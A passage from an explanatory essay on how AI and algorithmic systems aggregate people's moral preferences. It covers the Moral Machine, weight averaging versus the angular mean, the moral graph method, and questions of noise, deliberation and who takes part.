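To check the shortcut, they compared its choices with those of a Borda count based on the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging loses little compared with letting the models vote. The comparison doesn't test whether the models describe the visitors well. They may not, because each visitor gave only about 14 answers, which many different sets of 23 weights can fit. In a simulation with only ten features, models learned from 30 answers per person led to the correct group choice 84.3 per cent of the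 time, and models learned from 100 answers did so 92.4 per cent of the time.

Later researchers improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights. This is sensible with so few answers, but it pulls the estimates for people with unusual weights towards the average before anyone has voted.

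The choice of features is also disputed. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether a car should consider gender or profession. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race, as the website did, is itself an ethical choice, so the result is neither an accurate record of a culture's values nor an ethically justified rule. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone could tell whether the resulting decision is moral. A vote can't answer that question, though it may be a fair way to decide when people disagree about the answer.

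In a parallel project on kidney exchange, 289 online workers compared eight types of patient, and researchers used their answers to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues object to how that project set its weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. The European calculation has a similar flaw, because it used the share of religious people as a measure of strength of preference.

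### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the averaging of weights in a population with just two groups. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree, from 0° if they always agree to 180° if they never do. Feffer and colleagues assume that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, so two groups at 90° disagree about half of all pairs. For a minority of 30 per cent, their model gives these results:

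| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority therefore loses influence as the disagreement grows, which is when it needs influence most. The figures in the table apply when both groups report honestly. If both groups exaggerate strategically and reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

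*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with the angular mean, which minimises squared angles instead of squared distances. If there are two groups and the minority is 30 per cent of the population, the collective arrow lies 30 per cent of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's. The minority then wins 30 per cent of disputes, whatever the angle between the two arrows. For any number of groups, the paper proves under a similar assumption about the options that each group will, on average, agree with the collective ranking on a share of pairs at least as large as its share of the population.

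The researchers tried several rules on data from the Moral Machine, the food charity and a newer kidney study with 404 people. On the original data, all the rules treated people almost equally well, because people's weights were fairly similar. When they kept only the two features that divided people most, the ordinary average broke the guarantee in two of the three datasets, while the angular mean satisfied it in all three.

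The guarantee gives substantial protection to a large bloc of like-minded people but almost none to an individual. With 404 people, each is guaranteed agreement on only 1/404 of pairs, or about 0.25 per cent. By the published figures, the least satisfied person in the original kidney data agreed with the group on about a third of pairs under every rule, whereas a random ranking would have matched that person on about half. On the two most divisive features, the angular mean met the guarantee even though the least satisfied person agreed with the group on less than 1 per cent of pairs.

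### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject both averaging values and voting on them. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, to help decide how a chatbot should answer difficult questions. Each participant picked one of three cases, in which a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

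A chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 then interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life. It turned the answers into a card listing what the person attends to for its own sake and not just as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, for instance, might care whether it is open and whether it is intimate, but only intimacy would go on a card. The chatbot produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

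The cards are much narrower than words such as "honesty". One person who values honesty might attend to the limits of the evidence, and another to how a listener could misunderstand. A ranking of single words hides such disagreements about meaning. The cards address some of them, but they require a longer list.

Next, each participant read three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Participants said whether the character had become wiser. The new value counts as wiser if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 links.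 Participants spent a median of 15 minutes on the whole process.

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons for not simply counting which values are most popular. One is that people's values depend on their situation, so an average of the values of a single city-dweller and a small-town parent may suit neither. The other is that people learn. Someone may hold a value only because they have never come across a better one, and an average would reflect "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

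Their evidence for the second reason comes from the abortion question. They treated women who had had or considered an abortion as experts and found 60 conversations with them. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of these, or about 13. As more participants judged the stories, this value rose to the top of the graph's ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This evidence covers only one value on one question, and the definition of an expert is open to dispute, since a participant who opposes abortion might have chosen a priest.

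### Counting judgements of wisdom

Judgements about wisdom also need an aggregation rule. Klingefjord and colleagues use majority voting to create each link and PageRank to find the best value for each context. Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages. Part of each value's score goes to the values judged wiser than it, so being judged wiser than a highly rated value raises a value's score a lot.

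Suppose people judge value X wiser than five minor values, and value Y wiser than X. There are no other links. Every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85 per cent of its score, a common setting:

| Share passed on | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.25 | 5.46 | Y |
| 80% | 5.00 | 5.00 | Tie |
| 75% | 4.75 | 4.56 | X |

Counting links would put X ahead of Y by five to one. PageRank may rank Y higher, but that depends on a number someone has to choose, like p in the distance rule.

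The links also rest on few votes. With three stories each, 500 people can give at most 1,500 judgements, an average of no more than 15 per link, and eight people are a majority of 15. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A good test would be to show some participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction and see how many approve of that too.

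Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as they did for Ana, Ben and Carla. The researchers found only one small cycle and ignored its links. In about 4 per cent of cases they could not resolve a conflict between values, so they left it out of the graph. For conflicts that are really about power, they suggest separate AI models for different groups, or an ordinary vote.

I think the reply refutes the claim that the method avoids aggregation, but much of the original argument still holds. Participants who judge a story have read a reason for changing from one value to another, and they can vote against their own value. A popularity count doesn't collect this information. However, the method can identify wisdom only if a majority accepts it once someone has explained it, because an insight that most people would reject doesn't get a link.

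About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy than an online vote on written statements. Some of this approval may have come from enjoying a personal interview. Nobody had yet trained a chatbot on the graph, so participants were judging the graph and not the behaviour it would produce.

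Much of the recent research on AI and disagreement does not aim to set a shared rule. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works available by October 2026 and classify 29 by aim and by whose opinions they use. Counting each combination of the two separately, 18 concern models that reproduce how often people give each answer, 16 concern models that adapt to a stated perspective, and four concern models that present a range of views. All three aims leave the disagreement in place, which suits a chatbot better than a group that must make one decision together, such as a food charity allocating a single van-load of bread.

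### When people change their answers

The same person sometimes answers the same moral question differently. In the food trial, one volunteer sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. For participants who answered up to 100 comparisons, the models predicted about 90 per cent of their answers. The models may have missed the rest because participants answered inconsistently or because the models were too simple.

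Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across many voters, and in a large group it often will. Suppose 60 per cent prefer option A to option B, and everybody answers against their own view one time in ten. A then gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent of the votes. A would keep its majority at any error rate below a half.

Random errors in people's answers don't cancel out if one side makes them more often than the other. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer A but find the choice hard and answer against their own view one time in five, while the 45 per cent who prefer B make that error only one time in twenty. A then gets 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 46 per cent of the answers and loses, even though most people prefer it.

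Researchers could ask everyone the same question several times and use each person's most common answer. In this example, asking three times gives A 49.6 per cent, just short of a majority, and asking five times gives it 51.9 per cent. Repeating the question helps only if the errors are independent, and people who remember their first answer may repeat it. Others may have changed their minds, which is not an error, and using their most common answer would discard the kind of learning that Klingefjord and colleagues want to keep.

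Mistaken answers are more likely to reverse the majority in a small group. Of the five people who ranked liberty, equality and security, three put liberty above equality. If each of the five has a one in ten chance of answering that question against their own view, the majority is reversed about 22 per cent of the time.

Inconsistency can also reduce a person's influence. In the Moral Machine formula, answers that look random produce weights close to zero, which add little to the average. Baharav and colleagues scale everyone's weights to the same length, which removes this effect. Their approach seems fairer to someone who wavers because she takes both sides seriously, but it also gives full influence to someone who clicked at random.

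### Talking before voting

Participants in these trials mostly expressed their priorities alone. Feffer and colleagues think that society should also help people to deliberate and give disadvantaged groups an effective voice, citing political theorists who argue that discussion combined with voting can lead to better outcomes than voting alone. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes a similar case about algorithms that assign pupils to schools. It argues that individual preferences are a useful signal, but that people also need more expressive ways to take part. In a discussion, a parent can object to the list of options, which she can't do on a form that only asks which of two schools she prefers.

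Advocates of deliberation need only claim that discussion can lead people to agree on what the question is, even if they still disagree about the answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla come to see their dispute as being about how much the state should control people's lives. The values then fall on a line like Black's, from liberty through equality to security, and Carla, who had ranked equality last, now ranks it second. All three still have different favourites, but the cycle has gone because equality beats both liberty and security by two to one.

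The food trial offers a partial parallel. Participants agreed fairly well on which considerations mattered, since all their models took account of both efficiency and need, and they disagreed mainly about how to balance the two. But they had built their models separately, so the agreement can't have come from discussion.

When participants saw each other's priorities, eight felt reassured by the shared principles and three were pleased by the differences. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also wondered whether others had put as much effort into their models as she had. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

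Her reaction fits the view that societies do not depend on shared objectives. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues for this view, and holds that groups stay together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, even though discussion cannot settle some of their disagreements. If that is right, a group will usually still need a voting rule after the discussion.

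### Who takes part

The people who eat the donated food had no vote in the Pittsburgh trial. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers.

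Such choices can decide the outcome under any rule. Suppose the charity's staff and the donors prefer a nearby pantry for a donation, while the recipient organisations and volunteers prefer a poorer one further away. With the trial's weights, the nearby pantry wins by 57 votes to 43. Now suppose the people who eat the food also prefer the poorer pantry and have 20 of the 100 votes, with everyone else's share reduced in proportion. The poorer pantry then wins by 54.4 to 45.6.

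A representative sample avoids only some of these problems. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer a certain answer. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still match the overall figure of 50 per cent. Researchers would find the error only if they checked each group separately, and small groups may have too few people for a reliable check.

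A representative sample of the population may also be the wrong group to ask. The 500 Americans in the moral graph trial included few people who had faced a decision about abortion, and Klingefjord and colleagues relied on the other participants to recognise what those people had learned. The food charity's participants gave more votes to those who knew the work. Someone who thinks the people most affected should have the most say would have started by finding the families who use the pantries.
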